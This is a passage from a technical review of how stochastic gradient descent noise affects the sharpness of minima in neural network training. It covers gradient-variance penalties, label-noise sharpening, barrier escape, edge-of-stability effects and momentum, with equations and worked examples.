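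SGD may also not lower any single measure of flatness when the noise has an arbitrary shape. The force −½λ′(x)⟨y²⟩ is minus the slope of ½λ⟨y²⟩ with the variance held fixed, even if the variance changes along the valley. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) describes the drift of SGD in the same way and calls it a "semi-gradient". Such a force always lowers some function of position if the valley floor is one-dimensional, but it need not if the floor has more dimensions. Damian and colleagues construct an example in which minibatch SGD cycles forever.

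The best evidence that such a drift occurs in trained networks comes from *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025). The researchers connected pairs of trained networks by low-loss paths whose curvature rose away from the ends. When they placed the weights partway along a path and let SGD move them only along it, the weights returned to the ends. In one case the weights returned even though the loss increased on the way, which the average gradient alone can't explain. They returned faster at higher learning rates, and the force also varied with batch size. These results are consistent with a force caused by fluctuations, but they don't show whether it follows the log-determinant, the trace or some other measure of curvature.

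In a valley with several sharp directions, noise can also move training toward sharper solutions. The total force is the sum of −½λᵢ′⟨yᵢ²⟩ over those directions, so strong fluctuations in one direction can lower its curvature while the curvature in the others rises by more. In the solvable model of *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, uneven label noise moves SGD along the set of solutions to sharper ones, and switching to full-batch gradient descent stops the movement. In *Neural Thermodynamics*, Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025) attribute both sharpening and flattening to a penalty on the size of minibatch gradients.

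## When does the same noise favour sharper solutions?

SGD can drift toward sharper solutions when gradient noise is weaker there. Among solutions with the same training loss, it tends to move to the one where the minibatch gradients vary least. If noise increases with curvature in the same way all along a valley, that solution is also the flattest. Label errors can change this relationship, so that the solution with the least noise is no longer the flattest.

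### The loss that SGD approximately follows

Each minibatch changes the weights before the next one acts on them, and this gives SGD a small bias. Suppose the training set consists of two minibatches with gradients g₁ and g₂ and Hessians H₁ and H₂. If SGD uses the first minibatch first, the weights move by −ηg₁, and the gradient of the second changes from g₂ to about g₂ − ηH₂g₁. Averaged over both possible orders, the two steps move the weights by

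$$-\eta(g_1+g_2)+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,(H_1g_2+H_2g_1)$$

Two full-batch steps would instead move them by −η(g₁ + g₂) + (η²/4)(H₁ + H₂)(g₁ + g₂). The difference is

$$-\frac{\eta^2}{4}(H_1-H_2)(g_1-g_2)=-\frac{\eta^2}{8}\,\nabla\|g_1-g_2\|^2$$

SGD therefore takes a small extra step toward weights at which the two minibatches have more similar gradients. Roberts (2021), in *SGD Implicitly Regularizes Generalization Error*, derived this drift, and also linked the variance of the gradients to the generalisation gap. Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extended the calculation to an epoch of m minibatches. On average, SGD stays close to the path of steepest descent on a modified loss:

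$$\tilde L(w)=L(w)+\frac{\eta}{4}\cdot\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\|\nabla L_k(w)\|^2$$

Here Lₖ is the loss on minibatch k. The average of ‖∇Lₖ‖² over minibatches equals ‖∇L‖² plus the trace of the noise covariance C. On the floor of a valley, L is the same everywhere and ∇L is zero, so the solutions differ only in (η/4) Tr C. Full-batch gradient descent has no gradient noise, so this penalty does not steer it towards any of these solutions.

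Measurements in trained networks fit the formula. When Smith and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates led to a smaller average squared minibatch gradient at the end of training. When Ziyin, Xu and Chuang lowered the learning rate after training a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs, the gradients grew, as expected if a lower learning rate weakens the penalty.

The derivation assumes that SGD uses each example once per epoch and that ηm is small. With a learning rate of 0.01 and 1,000 minibatches, ηm is 10, so the approximation is accurate only in directions with curvature well below 0.1. Beneventano (2023), in *On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement*, allowed for larger curvatures. He found that the penalty still acts along flat directions but is weak along sharp ones, where SGD behaves as if it drew every minibatch anew from the whole dataset.

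The modified loss therefore doesn't always agree with the argument from stationary fluctuations. If the noise variance is s times the curvature λ, both give a penalty of (ηs/4)λ. But if the noise is constant and isotropic, Tr C is the same everywhere, so the modified loss predicts no drift, while the stationary fluctuations push the weights toward lower ln λ.

### Least gradient variance and least curvature

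For squared error with one output, C is proportional to H if the label errors are equally strong on all inputs. The solution with the least gradient variance then also has the lowest trace of H.

A solution can have a lower trace of the gradient covariance without being flatter. Beneventano earlier concluded that SGD moves to the solution with the lower trace, "so the flatter one". He later distinguished the two properties in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, written with Xu, Chuang and Ziyin. The paper points out that earlier theorems about label noise covered only networks with a single output. With several outputs, the labels can be more reliable for some outputs than for others.

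Suppose the label errors average zero and don't depend on the inputs, and let v_min and v_max be their smallest and largest variances across the output directions. Then

$$v_{\min}\,\mathrm{Tr}\,H\;\le\;B\,\mathrm{Tr}\,C\;\le\;v_{\max}\,\mathrm{Tr}\,H$$

If v_min and v_max are equal, the gradient variance is a fixed multiple of the trace of H. If v_min is 1 and v_max is 100, one solution can have much more curvature than another and still have less gradient variance.

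### A network with two outputs

Xu and colleagues solved this problem exactly for deep linear networks. Their labels are a linear function of the input plus random errors, y = Vx + ε. A case with two layers, two inputs and two outputs is small enough to work out by hand.

Let the two inputs be independent with variance 1, and let V be the identity matrix, so each label is the corresponding input plus an error. The errors have variances v₁ and v₂. The training loss is lowest when W₂W₁ is the identity, and one family of solutions is

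$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}a_1&0\\0&a_2\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1/a_1&0\\0&1/a_2\end{pmatrix}$$

Changing a₁ or a₂ strengthens one layer and weakens the other without changing the output, so the resulting solutions all have the same loss and lie in one valley. Hidden unit j carries the signal aⱼxⱼ.

The gradient for a weight from hidden unit j to output i is −εᵢaⱼxⱼ. Adding the variances for the two outputs gives (v₁ + v₂)aⱼ². The gradient for a weight from input k to hidden unit j is −εⱼxₖ/aⱼ, and the variances for the two inputs add up to 2vⱼ/aⱼ². In total,

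$$B\,\mathrm{Tr}\,C=\sum_{j=1}^{2}\left[(v_1+v_2)\,a_j^2+\frac{2v_j}{a_j^2}\right]$$

The curvatures have the same form but don't contain the label errors. With the loss defined as half the squared error,

$$\mathrm{Tr}\,H=\sum_{j=1}^{2}\left[2a_j^2+\frac{2}{a_j^2}\right]$$

The trace of H is lowest when a₁ = a₂ = 1, where it is 8. Setting the derivative of the gradient variance with respect to aⱼ² to zero gives a different condition:

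$$a_j^4=\frac{2v_j}{v_1+v_2}$$

If the label errors have equal variance, this also gives a₁ = a₂ = 1, so SGD selects the flattest solution. With variances of 100 and 1, a₁² is about 1.41 and a₂² is about 0.14, so the trace of H is about 18.7. The table compares the two solutions under equal and unequal label noise with the same total variance.

| Solution | Trace of H | B Tr C, label variances 50.5 and 50.5 | B Tr C, label variances 100 and 1 |
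|---|---|---|---|
| a₁² = 1, a₂² = 1 | 8 | 404 | 404 |
| a₁² = 1.41, a₂² = 0.14 | 18.7 | 946 | 313 |

With unequal noise, the gradient variance falls by almost a quarter while the trace more than doubles. The second hidden unit connects to both outputs, so errors in the first label add noise to the gradient of its weight to the first output, even though that weight is zero. Weakening the second unit's signal reduces this noise, but its weight to the second output must then grow to keep the prediction correct. The larger weight makes the loss much more sensitive to the weights entering the second unit, which adds a lot of curvature but little noise, because the second label is nearly always accurate.

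The same solution follows without the modified loss. *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a model in which the noise is independent from step to step, so the result doesn't depend on kicks that cancel over an epoch. The relevant quantity for each hidden unit is the sum of its squared incoming weights minus the sum of its squared outgoing weights. In a single SGD step, the terms proportional to η cancel, and this difference changes by η² times the sum of the squared gradients for the incoming weights minus the same sum for the outgoing weights. The difference stops drifting when the noise is equally strong in the incoming and outgoing weights. In the example, this means 2vⱼ/aⱼ² = (v₁ + v₂)aⱼ², which is the condition above.

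With label variances of 10,000 and 1, the trace at the selected solution is about 146, while the flattest solution still has a trace of 8. Xu and colleagues show that, for networks of any depth, the selected solution is the flattest exactly when the label noise is equally strong in all output directions. Otherwise, its trace can be arbitrarily large.

They also show that SGD reaches the same sharpness whatever the starting weights, so sharpness rises during training if the run starts at a flatter point and falls if it starts at a sharper one. The direction of change is therefore weak evidence of which solutions SGD favours. A better test is to compare the final solution with the flattest one that fits the data equally well.

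### Tests in larger networks

Xu and colleagues first checked the theory in a three-layer linear network with two inputs and two outputs. When the label errors had a standard deviation of 10 on both outputs, the network converged to the flattest solution. When the standard deviations were 10 and 0.1, the network became sharper during training. Their formula gives a trace of 12 for the first case and about 258 for the second.

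They then tested several nonlinear networks. In most of these experiments, a small "student" network learned from the noisy outputs of a larger "teacher" network:

| Network | Task | Standard deviations of the unequal label noise |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network with 4 hidden units | Imitate a teacher with 100 hidden units | 3 for one output, 0.03 for the other |
| Small transformer | Imitate a larger transformer | 4 for one output, 0.04 for the others |
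| Two-layer network with 128 hidden units | Classify MNIST digits | 10 for five classes, 1 for the other five |

Each network reached a sharper solution with unequal noise than with equal noise. So did a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one element at a time. With both squared error and cross-entropy, increasing the noise imbalance in steps raised sharpness until it levelled off. The paper attributes the levelling off to limited training time, since the sharpest solutions take very long to reach.

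In these comparisons, the researchers made the noise unequal by reducing it in some outputs, so the unequal runs also had less noise in total. The comparisons alone therefore can't rule out that noise always pushes training toward flatter solutions, and that the unequal runs ended up sharper because they had less of it.

An experiment by Xu and colleagues indicates that gradient noise causes the sharpening, at least in linear networks. They trained a linear network with unequal label noise until its sharpness was rising, then switched from SGD to full-batch gradient descent, and the rise stopped. If the noise had been holding sharpness down, removing it should not have had this effect. The result also distinguishes this process from the rise in sharpness that occurs in full-batch training. They report the switch only for the linear network, so the evidence for a causal role is weaker in nonlinear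 networks.

The theory keeps only the leading effect of the learning rate, and Xu and colleagues say that very large learning rates might suppress the sharpening. This approximation failed in an earlier experiment by Ziyin, Xu and Chuang, who trained a two-layer linear network with unequal label noise. The network first became flatter and then sharper, with the gradient variance falling in both phases. In a third phase, sharpness and gradient variance rose together, which a penalty on gradient variance can't explain.

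Later work has adopted the result. *Learning the identity* (2026) repeats the distinction between equal and unequal label noise, and uses the same modified loss to predict which solution ordinary SGD selects. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) still derives a preference for flat minima, but it measures the Hessian relative to the Fisher information. Rescaling the layers changes both matrices together, so this measure should not detect the sharpening that occurs in the two-output example.

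### Ordinary classification

The result shows that SGD has no general preference for flatness, but it doesn't show that SGD usually makes real classifiers sharper. Whether it does depends on how errors are distributed across classes and inputs, and little is known about that distribution for realistic datasets.

The MNIST experiment is not a good substitute. Xu and colleagues wrote each label as ten numbers, with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. They added Gaussian noise to these numbers, rather than replacing correct digits with wrong ones, and applied softmax to turn the result into probabilities. With a standard deviation of 10, the noise is much larger than the 1 that marks the correct class. In the unequal case, the highest probability nearly always falls on one of the five noisier classes, whatever the picture shows. Mislabelled photographs are unlikely to have errors of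 this kind.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect a smaller effect with ordinary labels. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, C is approximately H/B if the model's probabilities match the true frequencies of the labels. The solution with the least gradient variance is then also the one with the lowest trace of H, even if some classes are much more uncertain than others. Squared error doesn't have this property, because it treats errors in every output as equally likely. The two solutions can still differ because trained classifiers don't match the label frequencies exactly, but unequal uncertainty between classes isn't enough by itself.

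Xu and colleagues suggest that text could drive transformers toward sharper solutions, because a word like "the" is often easy to predict while nouns and verbs are not. The argument above also casts doubt on this suggestion, since it implies that a language model whose probabilities matched the frequencies of the next word would have no such tendency, however much predictability varied. Their transformer experiment used synthetic data, so it doesn't test the suggestion.

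Many image classifiers also fit their training labels almost perfectly. Smith and colleagues note that when a network can fit every example exactly, the modified loss has the same global minima as the original, so the penalty can't favour either flat or sharp ones. Beneventano proved that once a network classifies most examples correctly, the penalty approximates a weighted trace of H, so it may favour flatter solutions before the fit is exact.

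## Why does noisy training leave or avoid sharp minima?

Gradient noise can keep SGD out of sharp minima in two ways. The noise can carry the weights over a barrier into another basin, which usually takes a very long time. The minimum can also be unstable, so that a small displacement produces noise that pushes the weights further away, and they leave within a few steps. Experiments on trained networks support instability much better than barrier crossing. But large steps also make sharp minima unstable without any noise, so noise causes only part of the movement towards flatter minima.

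### Escape over a barrier

At a minimum the full gradient is zero, so the next SGD step moves the weights only by −ηξ, where ξ is the gradient noise. This raises the loss by ½η²ξᵀHξ, and the average rise is

$$\tfrac12\,\eta^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(HC)$$

The trace Tr(HC) is the sum, over the eigenvectors of H, of the curvature along each eigenvector times the noise variance in that direction. Zhu and colleagues use it to measure how well a kind of noise drives the weights out of a minimum. They compare only kinds of noise with the same total variance Tr C, because stronger noise of any shape raises the loss more.

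Suppose a network has a million weights, with a curvature of 100 in ten directions and zero in the others, and the total noise variance is 1. If all the noise is in the ten sharp directions, Tr(HC) is 100. If the noise is isotropic, only one part in 100,000 falls in those directions, and Tr(HC) is 0.001. With two weights and curvatures of 100 and 1, noise proportional to curvature gives 99 and isotropic noise gives 50.5. The large advantage of aligned noise therefore comes from the many flat directions, where isotropic noise hardly affects the loss.

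Zhu and colleagues prove that this advantage grows with the number of weights if all but a few curvatures are very small and the noise along the sharpest direction is at least a fixed fraction of what it would be if noise were proportional to curvature. The noise in the flat directions doesn't need to follow the curvature.

The indicator describes only the first steps. In a bowl without level directions, the paper's formula for longer times approaches an average rise of (η/4) Tr C, which doesn't depend on the shape of the noise. Alignment then affects only how soon the loss rises, although in very flat directions isotropic noise would take far too long to reach that average. A higher average loss also doesn't mean that training has left the minimum. The chance that the loss has risen by at least δ is at most the average rise divided by δ, so a low indicator rules out a quick escape, but a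 high one doesn't guarantee it.

Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory for Deep Learning Dynamics*, calculated the escape time itself. They adapted a classic result from chemistry and physics about particles that cross an energy barrier. Let ΔL be the height of the barrier, which is the difference in loss between the minimum and the saddle point, the lowest pass out of the basin. Let λₐ be the curvature at the minimum along the escape route, and λ_b the size of the negative curvature at the saddle. The average escape time is

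$$\tau = \frac{2\pi}{\lambda_b}\exp\left[\frac{2B\,\Delta L}{\eta}\left(\frac{s}{\lambda_a}+\frac{1-s}{\lambda_b}\right)\right]$$

where s is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the route. Dividing τ by η gives the number of steps.

The formula assumes that C = H/B. Noise along a direction with curvature λ then acts like thermal noise at temperature ηλ/(2B), so the temperature is higher in a sharp basin than in a flat one. At constant temperature T, the escape time contains the factor exp(ΔL/T). Substituting the temperatures near the minimum and near the saddle for T gives the two terms in the exponent.

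The next table applies the formula with η = 0.1, ΔL = 0.1, λ_b = 10 and s = ½.

| Curvature at the minimum | Steps to escape, B = 20 | Steps to escape, B = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 340 | 19,000 |
| 2 | 1 million | 170 billion |

At a batch size of 20, lowering the curvature from 10 to 2 makes escape take about 3,000 times as long. With constant isotropic noise and the same barrier, it would take only √5 ≈ 2.2 times as long. Xie and colleagues conclude that SGD favours flat minima exponentially, and that large-batch training stays in sharp minima because it would need exponentially more steps to leave them. They measure sharpness by the curvature along the escape route, not by the trace or determinant of H.

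The theory assumes that the noise is weak, that escape follows a single most likely route, and that the weights settle into a steady distribution inside the basin before they leave. Xie and colleagues tested it on a standard ten-dimensional test function and on small fully connected networks, repeating each escape 100 times. The logarithm of the escape time rose linearly with B and with 1/η, as the formula predicts.

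Their test of sharpness adds less than it seems to. They multiplied every weight by √k before evaluating the loss, which multiplies all the curvatures by k. Apart from the change of units, SGD on this rescaled loss with learning rate η takes the same path as SGD on the original loss with learning rate kη. Changing k is therefore equivalent to changing the learning rate, and doesn't compare a sharp minimum with a flat one on the same loss surface.

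### Noise that grows on the way up

Xie and colleagues treat the noise near a minimum as fixed, although for squared error it is roughly proportional to the loss. Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021) corrected this in *Power-law escape rate of SGD* by setting the noise covariance to C = 2L·H/B, with H fixed at its value at the minimum. The noise is then weak at the bottom of the basin and grows stronger as the loss rises.

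They simplify the problem by measuring time with a clock that runs faster where the loss is higher. On this clock the noise is constant, and the downhill pull becomes ∇L/L, which is the gradient of ln L. The weights therefore behave like a particle at constant temperature on the surface ln L, and the height of the barrier is the logarithm of a ratio. With Lₐ for the loss at the minimum and L_b for the loss at the saddle,

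$$\text{escape rate}\;\propto\;\left(\frac{L_b}{L_a}\right)^{-\left(\frac{B}{\eta\lambda_a}+1-\frac n2\right)}$$

where n is the number of sharp directions at the minimum.

Two barriers of height 0.1 can start from different losses, one rising from 0.1 to 0.2 and the other from 0.01 to 0.11. If the curvatures are equal, the formula of Xie and colleagues gives the same escape time for both. The ratios of the losses, however, are 2 and 11. With B = 10, η = 0.1, λₐ = 10 and n = 2, the escape rate varies as this ratio to the power −10, so the second escape takes about 25 million times as long. If the loss at the minimum is zero, the escape rate is zero, as it should be, because SGD has no noise there.

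Mori and colleagues tested the formula on a network with ten hidden units that sorted MNIST digits into even and odd. They trained it until the loss levelled off at about 0.035, then measured how long the loss took to exceed various multiples of that value under SGD. The times followed a power law. The slopes matched the theory for n = 9, but the curvatures only suggested that n was around 10, so the match depends partly on a fitted value. The experiment also didn't test whether the weights entered another basin.

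*Dynamic of Stochastic Gradient Descent with State-Dependent Noise* (2020) compared types of noise in a simulation with two weights. Over 100 runs of 500 steps, noise that increased with the loss could reproduce SGD's rate of escape from a minimum, while constant noise could not.

The power-law formula also implies that a minimum is stable only if

$$n < 2\left(\frac{B}{\eta\lambda_a}+1\right)$$

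In the example above, the limit is 22 sharp directions. With more than that, the weights don't stay near the minimum, however high the barrier is. The model therefore already contains an instability that doesn't depend on a rare sequence of kicks.

### Is there a barrier to cross?

Draxler and colleagues (2018) found that nearly flat paths connect the minima of deep networks, a finding that Xie and colleagues themselves cite. This conflicts with escape theory's description of minima as separate basins. If such a path leads from a sharp minimum to a flat one, training need not cross a loss barrier to get there.

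Xie and colleagues reply that movement along such a path is negligible, because a direction without curvature has no noise. That is a good argument against random wandering along the path, but it doesn't exclude steady drift along a valley, which needs noise only across the valley floor. Barrier crossing could still matter between regions that no low path connects, but the theory doesn't show that training has to cross barriers to reach flatter solutions.

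The other difficulty is that SGD can escape sharp minima quickly, which is hard to explain if the waiting time grows exponentially with the height of the barrier. Wu and colleagues took networks that full-batch gradient descent had brought close to a sharp minimum and switched them to SGD at the same learning rate. In all their smaller models, SGD reached a region of high loss within ten steps. The minimum was stable under full-batch training, so the noise must have caused the escape, but by a faster mechanism than barrier crossing.

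### Minima at which SGD is unstable

In a simple example, a model has a single weight θ and two training examples, with losses 0 and ½ · 30θ². Both losses are zero at θ = 0, so there is no gradient noise at this minimum. The training loss is their average, ½ · 15θ², which has a curvature of 15. At a learning rate of 0.1, each full-batch step multiplies θ by 1 − 0.1 × 15 = −0.5, so the weight approaches the minimum.

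SGD with a batch size of 1 multiplies θ by 1 if it draws the first example and by −2 if it draws the second. On average, θ² and the loss both grow by a factor of 2.5 per step. Starting from a loss of one millionth, the average loss reaches 1 after about 15 steps. SGD would stay at θ = 0 if it arrived there exactly, but any displacement from that point grows.

Wu and colleagues turned this effect into a bound on curvature for networks that fit all their data with squared error. Near such a minimum, the average loss after one SGD step is the loss that a full-batch step would have reached, plus the contribution of the noise, ½η² Tr(HC). The first part can't be negative, so

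$$\mathbb{E}[L_{t+1}] \;\ge\; \tfrac12\,\eta^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(HC)$$

This is the same trace that Zhu and colleagues use, but here C changes with the loss. By the definition of the alignment factor μ, and because H equals G at an interpolating minimum, Tr(HC) = 2Lμ‖H‖_F²/B. The Frobenius norm ‖H‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared curvatures. Substituting gives

$$\mathbb{E}[L_{t+1}] \;\ge\; \frac{\eta^2\mu\,\|H\|_F^2}{B}\;L_t$$

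If the factor in front of the loss is greater than 1, the average loss grows exponentially. A minimum can therefore be stable only if

$$\|H\|_F \;\le\; \frac1\eta\sqrt{\frac B\mu}$$

In the example with one weight, μ is 1 and the bound is 10, so the curvature of 15 is too high.

Full-batch gradient descent with learning rate η only requires the largest eigenvalue to stay below 2/η, however many sharp directions there are. The table compares the two conditions for η = 0.1 and μ = 1, where the full-batch limit is 20.

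| Training | Limit | Directions with a curvature of 20 that it permits |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, B = 1 | ‖H‖_F ≤ 10 | None |
| SGD, B = 4 | ‖H‖_F ≤ 20 | 1 |
| SGD, B = 64 | ‖H‖_F ≤ 80 | 16 |
| Full batch | Largest eigenvalue ≤ 20 | Any number |

The limit of 20 on the largest eigenvalue still applies at B = 64, so the bound of 80 doesn't allow a curvature of 80 in any single direction. At this batch size, the noise rules out minima with many sharp directions rather than minima with one very sharp direction. The bound restricts a single direction more than the full-batch limit does only when the batch size is below 4.

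This result depends on both the size and the direction of the noise. Wu and colleagues show that if full-batch training is stable and the noise has a fixed upper limit instead of growing with the loss, the average loss rises at most linearly with the number of steps. If the noise grows with the loss but is isotropic, with the same total variance as noise proportional to curvature, the bound becomes Tr H ≤ √(pB)/η, where p is the number of weights. For a million weights, B = 1 and η = 0.1, this permits a trace of 10,000. A minimum with ten directions of curvature 10 has a trace of 100, so this bound doesn't exclude it. The bound for aligned noise does, because the minimum's Frobenius norm is about 32, more than three times what that bound allows.

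μ depends almost entirely on the sharpest directions, so the bound requires strong noise in those directions but doesn't require C to be proportional to H across the whole network.

In the experiments, the Frobenius norm stayed nearly constant as the model grew, while the trace of H increased. VGG and ResNet classifiers trained on the full CIFAR-10 dataset also left sharp minima exponentially fast. The final solutions satisfied the bound and came close to it in VGG-16 and VGG-19. The bound was tightest for small batches, as expected, because its derivation ignores the full-batch part of the step.

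This is good evidence that instability limits the curvature of the solutions SGD can reach. Solutions within that limit can still differ greatly in sharpness, and the argument doesn't imply that SGD prefers the flatter ones.

### Sharpness without gradient noise

Full-batch training also avoids very sharp minima. Cohen and colleagues (2021) found that the largest eigenvalue of H rises during full-batch training until it reaches about 2/η, then stays near that value while the loss keeps falling unevenly, a regime they called the edge of stability. At a learning rate of 0.01 the largest eigenvalue levels off near 200, and at 0.02 near 100. A larger learning rate is therefore enough to produce a flatter solution by this measure.

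When the curvature is above 2/η, the weights overshoot and oscillate more and more widely across the valley. These oscillations push the weights along the valley to a flatter part, just as fluctuations from gradient noise do. Once the curvature falls below 2/η, the oscillations shrink and the curvature starts to rise again.

Under SGD, the largest eigenvalue usually levels off below 2/η, and smaller batches lower it further. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, looked for a quantity that settles at 2/η in this case. They proposed batch sharpness, the average curvature that a minibatch's own loss has along its own gradient:

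$$\text{batch sharpness}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[g_b^{\top}H_b\,g_b\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\|g_b\|^2\right]}$$

Here g_b and H_b are the gradient and Hessian of the loss on one minibatch, and the averages run over all minibatches.

In the one-weight case, only the second training example has a gradient, and its curvature is 30. Batch sharpness is therefore 30, above the threshold of 2/η = 20, while the curvature of the full training loss is only 15. If the second example's curvature falls to 20, each SGD step multiplies θ by 1 or −1, so the displacement stops growing. Batch sharpness is then exactly 2/η, and full-batch sharpness is 10, half the limit for full-batch training.

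Andreyev and Beneventano trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a ResNet-14 on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared error. Across a range of batch sizes and learning rates η, batch sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed there. The largest eigenvalue of the full Hessian settled at a lower level that depended on the batch size.

A quantity that settles at 2/η doesn't prove that training is unstable. Andreyev and Beneventano show that a related ratio takes this value whenever the weights jitter around a minimum, even a flat and stable one. To tell the two cases apart, they raised the learning rate or cut the batch size in the middle of training. This should make ordinary jitter only somewhat larger, but near an instability it should throw the weights out of the region and make the loss spike.

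Raising the learning rate made the loss spike, but only if batch sharpness had already reached 2/η. Full-batch sharpness was below both the old and the new threshold, so one couldn't have predicted the spike from it. When the learning rate was lowered instead, batch sharpness eventually rose to the new threshold. Full-batch sharpness also rose, but it ended lower than in a run that used the smaller learning rate from the start, so the final sharpness depends on the training history as well as the current settings.

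### The gap below the full-batch limit

*SGD at the Edge of Stability* (Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis, 2026) derives how far noise should lower the largest eigenvalue. It adds gradient noise to Damian, Nichani and Lee's explanation of the full-batch case.

Let x be the displacement along the sharpest direction, and y the amount by which the largest eigenvalue exceeds 2/η. With ζ for the gradient noise in this direction, one step gives

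$$x_{t+1}=-(1+\eta y_t)\,x_t-\eta\,\zeta_t$$

and the average change in y over one step is

$$\eta\left(\alpha-\frac{\beta}{2}\langle x^2\rangle\right)$$

Here, α is the rate at which ordinary descent on the training loss raises the largest eigenvalue. β is the squared length of that eigenvalue's gradient, excluding the component along the sharpest direction, and it determines how strongly oscillations lower the sharpness. These symbols are unrelated to the two parts of the alignment factor.

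Sharpness stops changing on average when ⟨x²⟩ = 2α/β. The oscillations need this size to cancel the tendency toward sharper solutions, whether noise or overshooting produces them. For ⟨x²⟩ itself to remain constant, the shrinkage from one step to the next must balance the variance σ² of ζ, which gives

$$y\approx-\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{2\langle x^2\rangle}=-\frac{\eta\beta\sigma^2}{4\alpha}$$

The sharpness gap is therefore ηβσ²/(4α). With η = 0.01, ⟨x²⟩ = 0.01 and σ² = 20, the gap is 10, so the largest eigenvalue settles at 190 instead of the full-batch limit of 200. Noise already produces part of the required oscillation, so overshooting has to produce less and the curvature can stay below that limit.

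σ² is the noise variance along the sharpest direction alone. Two kinds of noise with the same σ² should cause the same gap, even if one follows the curvature in every other direction and the other doesn't. A measured gap is therefore no evidence that C is proportional to H. The alignment matters only because it puts more of the total noise into the sharpest direction than isotropic noise would.

Liao and colleagues trained several networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared error and a learning rate of 0.01, so the full-batch limit 2/η was 200.

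| Network | Largest eigenvalue, full batch | Largest eigenvalue, batch size 50 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, tanh | 207.8 | 190.8 | 17 |
| Convolutional, tanh | About 202 | About 131 | About 71 |

A fully connected network with ReLU units had a gap of about 16. In the first network, the gap shrank with batch size B as B^−1.27, close to the predicted B^−1, and the noise variance along the sharpest direction shrank as B^−1.21. At a batch size of 1,000, the largest eigenvalue was 207.4, almost the same as in full-batch training.

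The experiments confirm that smaller batches lower the sharpness, but not the size of the reduction that the formula predicts. The theory needs a positive α, measured along a smooth reference path, but Liao and colleagues measured it at the oscillating weights. It was often negative there, so they couldn't calculate the predicted gap reliably. The measured gap also fell as the learning rate η rose, roughly in proportion to η^−0.47, although η appears in the numerator of the formula. They attribute this to changes in α and β.

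Andreyev and Beneventano found no single power law relating the gap to batch size. The two papers measure the gap differently, which may explain part of their disagreement. Liao and colleagues subtract the largest eigenvalue from its value in full-batch training, while Andreyev and Beneventano subtract it from 2/η. In the fully connected tanh network, subtracting from 2/η would give a negative gap at a batch size of 1,000.

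Researchers also disagree about what kind of noise is needed. The model of Liao and colleagues adds noise to the gradient but keeps the Hessian the same for every minibatch. Andreyev and Beneventano argue that such noise leaves the sharpness limit at 2/η, and that sharpness settles lower under SGD because the curvature itself differs between minibatches. In their experiments, full-batch training reproduced the lower plateau of SGD at batch size 16 when the added noise came from randomly reweighting the examples, which changes both gradient and curvature. Isotropic noise and noise with only the diagonal entries of SGD's covariance did not reproduce it.

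Andreyev and Beneventano say that even noise with the same covariance as SGD's fails, but the diagonal version they describe discards much of the noise's alignment with the sharp directions. In Wu and colleagues' analysis, noise with the full covariance would be enough to make a minimum unstable, as long as the covariance changes with the weights as SGD's does. To decide between these accounts, one would have to inject noise with the full covariance and update that covariance at every step.

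The loss function matters too. When Liao and colleagues trained the convolutional network with cross-entropy, the largest eigenvalue peaked at about 85 to 105 and then fell to between 14 and 18, far below the limit of 200. Batch size made no meaningful difference, even with full-batch training. The network soon fitted its small training set almost perfectly, and the curvature fell along with the loss. The evidence for the gap therefore comes from training with squared error, while most classifiers use cross-entropy.

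### Step size and noise together

In the fully connected network of Liao and colleagues, the learning rate had a much larger effect on sharpness than noise did. Raising the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.02 lowers the full-batch limit on the largest eigenvalue from 400 to 100. At a batch size of 200, noise lowered the eigenvalue by a further 4.3 (about 1% of the limit) at the smaller learning rate and 2.3 (about 2%) at the larger one.

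Noise contributed more with smaller batches and in the convolutional network. At a batch size of 50, it lowered the largest eigenvalue by 8% in the fully connected network and by 35% in the convolutional one. Getting the same reductions without noise would require raising the learning rate by about 9% and 54%, respectively. Noise's share of the flattening therefore varies greatly between networks, even with the same data and loss function.

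Momentum shows most clearly that the two effects can't simply be added. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in networks trained with squared error, momentum m and learning rate η, batch sharpness settled at about 2(1 − m)/η with small batches and 2(1 + m)/η with large ones. For η = 0.01 and m = 0.9, these values are 20 and 380, compared with 200 for SGD without momentum. Adding momentum therefore keeps training in much flatter regions when noise dominates, but allows it to reach sharper ones when there is little noise.

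They attribute this to momentum, which lets the effects of gradient noise accumulate over several steps. When noise dominates, SGD with learning rate η and momentum m has the same stability limit as plain SGD with a learning rate of η/(1 − m). In a test with a batch size of 4, a learning rate of 0.001 with a momentum of 0.9 led to about the same largest Hessian eigenvalue as a learning rate of 0.01 without momentum, although the weights took different paths. As in the experiments without momentum, changes that pushed batch sharpness above its plateau made the loss spike.

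On a training set of 8,000 images, the small-batch limit held for batches of up to about 16. Andreyev and colleagues note that much practical training on CIFAR-10 falls between the two regimes, where the plateau rises gradually with batch size and neither formula gives its value.

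## Do flatter solutions generalise better?

When networks share an architecture, a training set and most of their training settings, the flatter ones often do better on new data. The relationship can disappear or reverse when researchers vary data augmentation or the amount of data. Attempts to change flatness directly have not yet shown that flatness improves generalisation. The theoretical reasons to expect a link depend heavily on how one measures flatness.

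### Why flatness might help

New examples give a slightly different loss surface, so the minimum of the test loss is slightly away from that of the training loss. If the two minima are a distance d apart along a direction with curvature λ, the test loss at the trained weights is ½λd² above its minimum. This gap should therefore be smaller for a flatter solution.

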